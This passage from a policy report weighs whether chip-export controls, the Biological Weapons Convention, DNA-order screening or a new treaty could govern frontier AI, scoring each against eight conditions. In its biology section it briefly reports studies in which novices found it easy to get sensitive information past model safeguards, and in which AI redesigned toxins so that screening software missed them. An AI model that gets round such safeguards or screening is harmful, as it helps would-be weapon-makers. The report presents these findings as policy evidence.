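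A late reply is much weaker evidence, because the chip may still be in Singapore on a slow network. Smugglers can also disconnect a chip, and regulators then know that something is wrong but not where the chip went. CSET therefore expects pings to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. It calls the expense feasible but "non-trivial", and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. A ping also doesn't identify the user. A Chinese company can legally or illegally rent chips in Malaysia that are where they should be, and Huang told senators that knowing the end user was "a real problem".

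Belfield's other on-chip features are further from being ready. Limits on networking would prevent buyers from joining chips into a cluster large enough for frontier training. Remote enforcement would slow or stop a chip that did not receive regular approval. With multiparty control, a training run could start only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. He also describes a proposal to send tasks to random chips and treat slow answers as a sign that the chips are busy with an undeclared run. Developers would have to make these features secure and cheap before any treaty could rely on them. Huawei's chips, which China makes itself, would have them only if Beijing agreed.

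### Scores for the hardware part

The table scores two possible hosts for a rule that would track advanced chips and make access depend on safety. The supplier group consists of the governments that now adopt matching controls outside Wassenaar. It has no charter or secretariat, so it is barely a regime yet.

| Condition | Wassenaar | Supplier group | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared activity | Met | Met | Both already deal with computers, chips and chipmaking equipment |
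| 2. Usable instruments | Partly met | Partly met | Lists and licences work on chips, but neither has a registry or international inspectors |
| 3. Affordable restraint | Partly met | Partly met | Tracking is affordable; states without access would lose a great deal |
| 4. Agreed harm | Partly met | Partly met | Members worry about military use and agree less about accidents or loss of control |
| 5. Willing key states | Not met | Partly met | Russia can block Wassenaar; the main suppliers cooperate on denial, but China is outside both |
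| 6. Manageable pace | Partly met | Partly met | Governments can revise lists yearly or faster, but small amounts of hardware will do more each year |
| 7. Legal and organisational room | Partly met | Partly met | Wassenaar needs no ratification but exists to prevent military build-ups; the supplier group has no staff |
| 8. Cost of leaving it out | Met | Met | Untracked chips feed military programmes and weaken controls that members already have |

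Condition 2 scores lower here than it did for chip records in general, because the earlier score did not depend on what any one host has. The hardware part still scores better than frontier AI as a whole on several conditions, and consent is the only condition it scores "not met" on.

### Can controls that exclude China carry a safety rule?

Many researchers want to regulate AI through computing power because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues quote. "Excludable" means that suppliers can deny it to someone. A government can use this to enforce a safety rule or to hold back a rival, and American policy has mainly used it against a rival. A White House spokesman said after the Senate hearing that the best chips must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies". Scott wanted the door to China "slammed shut". Chen and Tozzi (2026)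 urge Washington to rally its partners to keep chipmaking equipment from China because of its military ambitions, in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

In July, Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). If the same governments added a safety rule to the same controls, Chinese officials would have good reason to see it as another restriction, whatever its purpose. They are already suspicious of the hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip that the United States had allowed the company to sell in China.

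A safety rule that relied only on export controls would miss both American and Chinese developers. Export controls do not apply when Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, so American developers need no foreign permission. Taiwan could in theory refuse to ship chips to the United States, but it depends on the United States for its defence. Chinese developers are already cut off and would have nothing further to lose by ignoring the rule. China's absence would arguably matter little, since American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and Chinese chips trail by years, but the rule would not reach those American companies either. It would mainly restrain other countries, which have few frontier developers.

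Belfield would also require members to regulate their own developers and submit to the new agency. That would close the gap in the United States if Washington agreed, but it has so far refused to consent. He thinks the agency would probably start without China.

The best reply to the charge that a supplier club excludes countries is that it can offer them access in return for safeguards. Belfield points out that the present controls cut China off, whereas his agreement would give it a way to regain access. Nuclear suppliers have made such a bargain work. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has generally required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities. Outsiders have also been able to join supplier clubs. China joined the group in 2004, and India, which once saw the export-control groups as a way to deny it technology, now belongs to Wassenaar.

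The offer currently looks weak for China. Beijing is discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips even where Washington would license them. A ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell sales would also leave American negotiators with little to trade in that period unless the final text allowed exceptions. China has reason to doubt that access would last, because the Trump administration has used export controls as leverage in trade talks, according to SIPRI. Safety inspections would not meet the main American objection either, because a data centre could pass every test and run military software the next day. IAEA inspectors do not have an equivalent problem with fuel rods, which take time and a large plant to turn into weapons.

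These objections would weaken if China's own chip programme stalled, or if both governments came to fear an accident more than each other's armies. Multiparty control might then help, since requiring both Chinese and American approval keys would prevent either side from using an off switch alone. Bromley and Maletta suggest a smaller step, in which members of the export-control groups would review China's old applications, including the one to Wassenaar. Membership would let Beijing help write the control lists, but it would also give Beijing a veto over them, as Russia already has.

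The offer is more promising for countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, which want many advanced chips but cannot make them. Belfield expects some of them to resent the conditions, as many states resent the privileges of the nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But they could gain access to chips by accepting a registry and inspections, and suppliers have a reason to insist on these conditions because chips that reach China illegally tend to pass through third countries.

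## Could the biological part be attached to an existing regime?

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, already bans biological weapons designed with AI, so governments would not have to amend it to outlaw them. Nearly 190 states belong, including the United States, China and Russia. But the convention gives them almost no way to find out whether anyone is breaking the ban, and it imposes no direct obligations on the companies that build AI models.

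### A ban defined by purpose

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins without a peaceful justification. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has it too. Guthrie (2026) notes that the ban therefore covers pathogens nobody has yet discovered. Members review the biological convention every five years and have repeatedly confirmed that it applies to all relevant scientific developments.

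Attaching the biological part to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention would take little legal work, because the convention already covers AI-designed pathogens, which did not exist when it was drafted. The ozone treaty, by contrast, had to be amended to cover HFCs.

The ban alone does not control AI models, though, because a model is not an agent, a toxin or a means of delivery, and it has many peaceful uses. The convention also binds states, not companies. Article IV comes closest to covering AI developers, since it requires each member to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory. A government could read that as a duty to make developers block certain kinds of help, but other members could not insist on this reading or check whether the government had acted on it.

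The convention has been weak on verification from the start. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol through the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. That leaves a yearly exchange of information, which many members skip.

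The biological convention's support unit has four full-time staff, one of them in a temporary post, and the convention has no standing science body. The chemical weapons organisation (OPCW) is far larger, and its scientific advisers have delivered their report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### How much AI helps beginners

Whether governments need to do more than keep the ban depends partly on how much AI helps people who could not otherwise make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use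 the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance somewhat or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of their models fell over the weeks.

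The trial was too small to settle the matter. If AI does raise the completion rate 1.4-fold, from 6.6 to about 9.2 per cent, researchers would need well over a thousand people in each group to detect that reliably by the usual statistical standards. Nobody is likely to run such a trial soon, so governments will probably have to decide without a clear answer on the outcome that matters most.

The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. This comparison may favour the novices, because the experts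 had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that people had not yet learned to get the most out of the tools. In the same study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The two results are compatible because the computer study required only a correct answer, while people in the laboratory still had to carry out the task by hand, and the models often gave wrong advice on the harder steps. Earlier trials by Anthropic found a notable benefit in planning how to acquire a weapon, though Zhang and colleagues point out that such trials had only eight to ten participants.

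All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and companies have released much stronger ones since, so the laboratory result is poor evidence that beginners would fail today. It is better evidence that a model's test score can greatly overstate what its users achieve, which is a problem for any treaty that would use test scores to trigger controls.

### Four years of talks in Geneva

At their 2022 review conference, members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group is open to every member and decides by consensus. Its chair circulated a full text in October 2025, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which proposed a Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism with two standing bodies:

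- a Review Group, to which every member could nominate one expert, meeting for four days a year;
- a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts from that group, meeting for six days a year.

Members could also create temporary groups on narrow subjects. The mechanism would only advise. Review conferences would choose its broad themes by consensus, and members could pick topics within them at their yearly meetings. The draft would also have raised the support unit's staff from four to seven. Another working group would have examined how to verify compliance, but it would not have had to report until the review conference due in 2032.

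The draft refers to "emerging and converging technologies", a phrase broad enough to include AI. In *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson urged members to make the intersection of AI and the life sciences the mechanism's first theme, arguing that "AI model updates happen in weeks, while our diplomatic cycles take years". The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes a trial run of such a body, in which 38 experts from 32 countries took AI as their test subject and concluded that members would need continuous review of it.

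The chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, raised AI when he opened the ninth session in August 2026. He mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such abilities and governments' understanding of how to prevent their misuse. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), two delegations, Iran's and Russia's, had been raising objections in recent sessions. Their ministers had met a week earlier and agreed to cooperate more closely on the convention.

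The disputes are mostly old, and the hardest is over trade. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment or materials, while exporting countries insist on their sovereign right to refuse. Russia wants members to consider its proposal for reports on military laboratories abroad. The United States questioned wording on "legally-binding" verification, though it was not one of the two persistent objectors. It alone resisted money for cooperation projects from donors that are not members, such as the European Union. In February it had also wanted to limit any verification to the convention's first two articles.

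None of the reported objections concerns studying AI. But a member that dislikes the passage on trade can hold up the passage on science, because members have agreed to each paragraph only on the assumption that they will agree to the whole. Russia had already shown how much one delegation can obstruct. In December 2025 it repeated procedural objections from the previous two years, and the yearly meeting of members opened and closed on the same day (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025).

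The group has nevertheless made progress. It had hoped to finish in 2025 but had to continue into 2026 (Guthrie, 2025). In February 2026, members had formally accepted about 70 per cent of the text. By the end of August they had accepted 93.5 per cent, including passages agreed only in informal talks. They made comparatively good progress on the science mechanism, agreeing on its reporting schedule and temporary groups.

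The group's mandate expires at the end of its tenth session, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. António Guterres told delegates on the first day that the convention had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

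The United States has separately proposed using AI to enforce the convention. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would develop an AI system to verify compliance, and American officials presented the proposal to members in Geneva that December, with many details unresolved. Software might help analysts spot suspicious patterns in trade data or satellite images, but it would still need information that members do not currently have to supply. The proposal at least gives the American government its own reason to keep discussing AI under this treaty.

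### Export lists and a Security Council resolution

The Australia Group avoids the consensus problem in Geneva because the main objectors, Russia, China and Iran, are not members. Russia therefore cannot block additions to the group's export control lists as it reportedly does at Wassenaar. The group is an informal arrangement in which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate export licences for materials and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Governments formed it in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly from ingredients bought legally abroad.

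The group's lists already cover pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment. In 2021 members added some of the software that DNA-making machines use to turn digital designs into genetic material, so they have experience of controlling code. They could in principle add specialised AI models for designing pathogens or toxins in the same way, without a treaty amendment.

However, the lists exempt software in the public domain, so they would probably not cover open-weight models. A general-purpose model would be even harder to list because it has so many ordinary uses. Export law also deals mainly with transfers across a border. A foreign customer who queries a model in an American data centre receives answers but not the model itself, and American law has generally not treated such remote use as an export of the software.

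Using the Australia Group would also cause diplomatic problems. Governments that complain in Geneva about refused exports often have this group in mind, and longer control lists would confirm their suspicion that rich countries use security as a reason to keep technology to themselves. The same governments would have to approve the science mechanism.

Security Council Resolution 1540 fits the danger better because it targets terrorists and other private groups. The worry about AI and biology is mostly about individuals and small groups, since states that want biological weapons can hire experts. The resolution requires domestic controls over "related materials", which include technology covered by national control lists or by treaties and arrangements such as the Australia Group. If the Australia Group listed a type of AI design tool, one could therefore argue that every government had to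 control it.

Countries that never joined the Australia Group and do not accept its lists would resist that argument. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 includes all fifteen Council members and works by consensus, so Russia or China could stop it from endorsing this reading. The resolution would be most useful as legal support for governments that already wanted to regulate AI developers, and would do little about those that did not.

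### Screening DNA orders

A digital design for a microbe is harmless until someone makes the microbe, and most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies. Those companies can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. No treaty requires this screening, but the larger companies began doing it voluntarily and formed a consortium in 2009 to share standards.

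Screening suits a treaty better than controls on models do. It applies where a digital design becomes a physical product, it involves far fewer businesses than the number using AI, and it protects against dangerous designs from any model, including open-weight ones. UNIDIR (2026) describes a free screening tool from IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, that providers can use to check orders for risky sequences across more than fifty regulatory frameworks. Speakers at a UNIDIR event in August thought such tools could help members carry out their duties under Article IV of the convention.

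A review conference could go further and record an agreed understanding that Article IV calls for DNA screening. This would attach screening to the treaty by interpretation, without ratification. Members whose firms sell DNA would have to require screening, but firms that already screen would lose little and would no longer face cheaper competitors that do not screen.

AI also makes screening harder. In October 2025 researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The software makers improved their products before the paper appeared, and the updated tools caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. A treaty should therefore require companies to keep their screening current, and should leave the list of sequences to experts. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA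 also limit screening, because their users don't need to order it from anyone.

### Is an agreement on AI and biology realistic?

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis (2026) describes calls for an international agreement to control AI's use in making biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Leaders would have to share a perception of the threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis, and agree that they should act on it together. He finds China and Russia unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. An agreement would also need a small number of participants, so he thinks the UN, with its diffuse membership, is the wrong place to begin. He thinks an agreement without China would be of limited value.

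Lewis doubts that AI changes the danger as much as people fear. He thinks biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. AI helps design them but doesn't remove those difficulties.

Part of this is unconvincing. Only nine of the 153 people in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks in eight weeks, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to produce an effective biological weapon in the 1990s despite having plenty of money and trained scientists. Lewis also treats the record of use as almost empty, mentioning only a salad bar and a subway car. But the Japanese army spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Fear of infecting oneself deters armies more than it deters someone who wants to die or to kill indiscriminately.

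His argument about negotiations is stronger. Four years of talks in Geneva show how a few governments can delay measures that almost all others accept, and those measures do not restrict anyone's AI.

Supporters of the convention rarely ask for what Lewis rejects. In *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants members to finish the working group's package and then find the money, expertise and political support to make it work. Speakers at UNIDIR's event agreed that a science mechanism should remain strictly advisory. UNIDIR also reported on practical tools that need no formal inspections, such as an index by the research organisation RAND that grades AI tools for biology by risk, so that governments can single out dangerous ones without restricting all research. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the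 biothreat spectrum* (2026), Khotcholava treats AI as one of several threats that members should address, along with attacks on agriculture.

The two sides differ mainly over what an agreement is for. Lewis is thinking of limits that powerful states would accept because they trust that rivals are bound too, and his conditions are reasonable for such limits. Expert advice requires much less trust, since a government loses nothing if its rival ignores the advice. Lewis also writes that managing the risk means asking how to supplement existing agreements, such as the 1972 convention. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's supporters could agree with that, but they would still have to explain how a body that meets for a few days a year would lead to stronger measures. Members have discussed science at the convention's meetings for decades without regaining what they lost in 2001.

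### Scores for the biological part

The table shows scores for two proposals for extending the Biological Weapons Convention. One would add regular expert review of AI's effect on biological weapons. The other would legally require members to make AI developers prevent their models from helping weapon-makers.

| Condition | Expert review | Duty on developers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared activity | Met | Partly met | Members already review developments in biology; the ban covers the weapon, but AI companies are new to the treaty |
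| 2. Usable instruments | Partly met | Not met | Members have meetings and reports but no science body yet, and no inspectors |
| 3. Affordable restraint | Met | Partly met | Advice costs little; some developers already have safeguards, but strict ones hamper honest biologists and cannot bind open-weight models |
| 4. Agreed harm | Met | Partly met | All members condemn the weapons; studies disagree about how much AI helps |
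| 5. Willing key states | Partly met | Not met | Most members want the review, but other disputes can block it; major powers have resisted less demanding measures |
| 6. Manageable pace | Partly met | Partly met | The ban does not go out of date, but review themes would last five years and safeguards need frequent changes |
| 7. Legal and organisational room | Partly met | Partly met | The text allows both without amendment; four staff could not run either properly |
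| 8. Cost of leaving it out | Met | Met | Models that help people make weapons would undermine the treaty's only purpose |

There is a good legal basis and a strong motive for the duty on developers, but no consent and no way to check compliance. A government could already impose the duty at home under Article IV, but other members would learn of it only if that government told them.

The most plausible small step is Nelson's proposal to create the science mechanism and make AI its first subject. The 2027 review conference could do both without amending the convention. Experts from the United States, China and Russia could then examine the same evidence in a forum that, unlike the UN's AI panel, can cover military as well as civilian biology. They could ask for laboratory trials with current models and larger groups, and compare the results with developers' reports of their own tests.

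The usefulness of the advice would depend on its timing. A mechanism that members approved in 2027 would probably not report before 2028, and the Reporting Committee's six days a year would be too few to follow AI closely. The temporary groups could be quicker, since members have provisionally agreed that one can be convened with 60 days' notice, or less if its experts agree. The members' yearly meeting should have the power to start such a group, because the next review conference might not take place until 2032.

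If the December session fails, governments that want the advice could pay for a standing version of the InterAcademy Partnership's trial without waiting for Russia and Iran. They could invite every member to send an expert, although the reports would have no official status in the convention. Some delegates have also begun to discuss moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The protocol would suit investigations of alleged attacks and the science behind them, but it does not ban making the weapons, which is the stage where AI would help.

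## Would a new treaty do better than an existing one?

When one member can block progress under an existing treaty, the others can try writing a new one. For frontier AI, that would help mainly if the existing treaties' poor scores come from the treaties themselves, rather than from the technology or the states that lead in it.

### What a new treaty would fix

Four of the eight conditions are mostly about the host treaty. Negotiators who start afresh can name AI developers as the subject of their treaty, so it needs no shared activity with an older one (condition 1). They can write whatever mandate they agree on, which meets the legal half of condition 7, though they would have to find the staff and money that the IAEA and the OPCW already have. Condition 8, that leaving the issue out would harm the existing treaty, no longer applies. A new treaty therefore has one less condition to meet,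 but its negotiators also lose a motive to act. For example, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a reason to act on AI-designed poisons because they have a treaty to protect.

Usable instruments (condition 2) would improve less. A new treaty could give inspectors the right to test a model before its release, a right no existing body has, but models would remain just as hard to count.

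The other four conditions would burden any treaty. An American company barred from training a larger model would lose as much under a new treaty as under an amendment (condition 3). The scientists who disagree about loss of control would still disagree (condition 4). Negotiators could include tacit acceptance from the start to speed up later changes (condition 6), but they would have to finish the treaty first. The UN climate convention took 37 months from the start of formal talks in February 1991 to its entry into force in March 1994, which is quick for a global treaty. At the slower of the UN scientific panel's two rates, the tasks that AI agents can finish would become about 39 times longer in 37 months.

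Condition 5, willing key states, depends partly on the host agreement, since Russia can block decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement and any member can block them in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Founders of a new treaty choose whom to invite and how to vote. Governments tired of the Convention's consensus rule did this with landmines, writing their own ban in 1997. More than 160 states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 five European members announced that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia. The ban still spared many civilians, but a limit on frontier AI without the United States and China would restrain almost no frontier developers.

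| Condition | Limits, under the hosts examined | Limits, under a new treaty | Audits and incident reports, under a new treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared activity | Not met or partly met | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 2. Usable instruments | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| 3. Affordable restraint | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 4. Agreed harm | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| 5. Willing key states | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
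| 6. Manageable pace | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| 7. Legal and organisational room | Not met or partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| 8. Cost of leaving it out | From not met (WTO) to met (OPCW) | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A new treaty would help most with audits and incident reports, because governments mostly accept the need for them and the main obstacle is that no existing body has authority over developers. For limits, a new treaty would remove only the smaller obstacles.

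### The proposals of 2026

In 2017, three leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 did so in 2026. Several governments followed up with proposals.

Singapore's Vivian Balakrishnan wants states to explore a framework convention, but he has tabled no text. Garekar reports that Balakrishnan also thought a new institution might do for AI some of what the ITU and the IAEA do in their fields. Turkey's president, Recep Erdogan, called for a common international legal framework in the same General Assembly debate.

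*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text of a declaration led by Finland and Norway on 21 September. Leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed it on the first day. They ask companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The text is milder than the call for binding oversight that Garekar describes, and it creates no legal duties for signatories. The United States and China are not among the signatories, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026).

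Unlike the others, the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, has been signed by developers. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists six governments and the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the call lacks teeth.

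António Guterres set the tightest deadline when he asked governments, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework" for AI risk within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The elements he listed were common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He did not say the framework should be a treaty. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide whether to pursue the request. Many participants had a different priority and asked for shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage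 AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is already running. The General Assembly set it up in 2025 alongside the scientific panel, and it first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Hickok and colleagues report that Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI and a network for building skills there. According to allAfrica, he said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion on AI. The Dialogue can't adopt rules. Governments should have a chance to reconsider its role in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when they are due to review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue, and Guterres's year also runs out that autumn.

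China has moved fastest from proposal to signed agreement. It announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). In November, the blogger Mchunu (2026), in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was taking the lead in ratifying, which suggests that most of the others had not yet done so.

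In June, Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five for its machinery. That score is therefore out of date, since WAICO now has a founding agreement and a list of members. Their score for its purpose still holds. They calculate it by subtracting a body's emphasis on rights and safety from its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness. WAICO gets +2.0, the UN Dialogue and panel get 0, and the European Union's AI Act gets −2.0. The Chinese spokesman said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South. Nothing in the reported aims would require China or any other member to hold back a model.

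Western governments have a new treaty too. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it under Joe Biden. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not cover national defence. A government with frontier developers could sign it easily because it does not limit what those developers build.

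| Initiative | Members or supporters | Binding force | Speed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN framework convention (Singapore) | Any state that ratifies | Yes, but light at first | Probably three years or more | An idea, with no draft |
| Finnish and Norwegian declaration | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | None | Immediate | Open for more signatures |
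| Paris Call | 6 governments and 10 companies at launch | None | Immediate | Open for more signatures |
| Guterres's framework | All UN members, if they agree | Undecided | One year, by his target | A request |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | None | Periodic meetings | First meeting held; review expected in 2027–28 |
| WAICO | 29 signatories in July, reportedly 38 founding members by November | A treaty, with no known limits on AI | One year from announcement to signature | Signed; China has ratified |

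None of these initiatives has both binding rules on frontier AI and the consent of the United States or China. The United States does not want a global scheme, and China has founded its own organisation, WAICO. A treaty campaign could therefore produce two camps. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has so far joined both. He signed the Nordic declaration, and his country is a founding member of WAICO.

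### Selling rules to importers

Countries without frontier developers may have more influence as customers than as negotiators. Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain market access. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted every government to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) also urged every country to exclude AI companies that fail basic safety requirements. He heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants a halt to the most dangerous AI development.

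The ozone treaty worked partly by banning trade with non-parties, and the fear of losing the European market helped change minds on HFCs. If Germany, Canada, Australia and the other signatories of the two declarations required the same outside audit of every model sold to them, developers would have to accept it or lose those customers. The signatories would not need US or Chinese consent, although the US might retaliate.

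The method works only on models that companies want to sell abroad. It would not affect models that a company keeps for its own research or an army keeps for its own use, and a company that could not sell a dangerous model in Europe might still train it. The method looks promising for spreading audits and incident reports, but it is a weak way to limit frontier development.

### One central body or many

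Whether to write a new treaty is a separate question from whether to create a central authority, since a new treaty can do without one and an existing body could fill the role. People often conflate the two questions because the best-known proposals, such as an IAEA for AI, involve both a new treaty and a central authority. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines centralisation separately, drawing on the history of other regimes.

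They found two reasons for centralising. The first is that a central body has more power over its members and over rival institutions. In one of their examples, the ozone and climate treaties conflicted over HFCs, and no higher body existed to settle it. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, was powerful enough that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. The second reason is that a central body is cheaper to take part in, which matters to small states and campaign groups that can't send experts to dozens of meetings.

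However, central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states hold most of the technology and companies know more about it than governments do.

A central body can also be fragile, because lobbyists need to capture only one organisation, and a public failure can discredit better proposals that come later. Negotiators have to choose between wide membership and strong commitments. Those who drafted the Paris Agreement on climate change weakened it so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States has since left it twice.

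Other effects depend on the design. When many forums exist, a government can take its case to whichever suits it. This may break a deadlock or let a powerful state escape a rule. Separate bodies sometimes come to work together, as tariff and regional trade agreements gradually did before they came under the WTO, but that took decades.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one would be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They advised governments to watch whether the existing bodies conflict, cooperate and fill gaps. In 2020 they listed AI that can outperform people at every task, and AI-enabled cyberwarfare, among the problems that no part of international law clearly covered. Six years later, it is fairly clear that a gap remains, because no existing body is obviously responsible for loss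 of control.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) are firmer and call efforts to consolidate AI governance premature. They prefer a network of many overlapping forums, modelled on the internet, which has no central government and runs on standards that loose groups of engineers and companies maintain. If one forum stalls, work continues in another. They also argue that rules for military AI have to begin with the United States and China, because no wider agreement is possible until those two agree.

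They are convincing about where to begin, but the internet is a doubtful model for safety rules. A network operator who ignores the internet's standards cannot connect to anyone else, so the standards need little enforcement, whereas an AI company that ignores a safety rule may get ahead of its rivals, at least for a while. Having many forums helps when any one of them could do the job, but at present none can order a developer to stop. Their argument holds up much better for shared testing methods or technical formats.

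### The ozone treaty's weak start

The eight conditions may be too strict for a new treaty. Before 1987, limits on CFCs would have scored badly on several of them, yet the Montreal Protocol became the most successful environmental treaty so far.

Birmpili recalls that in the 1980s alternatives to CFCs either did not exist or seemed too expensive or impractical. Some of the main industries opposed any controls, and the case for them rested on scientific theory. Manufacturers used ozone-depleting chemicals in thousands of products across 240 sectors, from refrigerators and fire extinguishers to asthma inhalers and shoe soles. In early 1985, negotiators tried to attach CFC limits to the Vienna Convention and failed, because the American side and the European Community each wanted rules that matched the steps they had already taken at home. When the parties adopted the Montreal Protocol in September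 1987, scientists had seen the ozone hole but were still finishing the expedition that tied it to CFCs.

| Condition | CFC limits, early 1985 | CFC limits, September 1987 | Frontier AI limits, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Affordable restraint | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| 4. Agreed harm | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| 5. Willing key states | Not met | Met | Not met |
| 6. Manageable pace | Met | Met | Not met |

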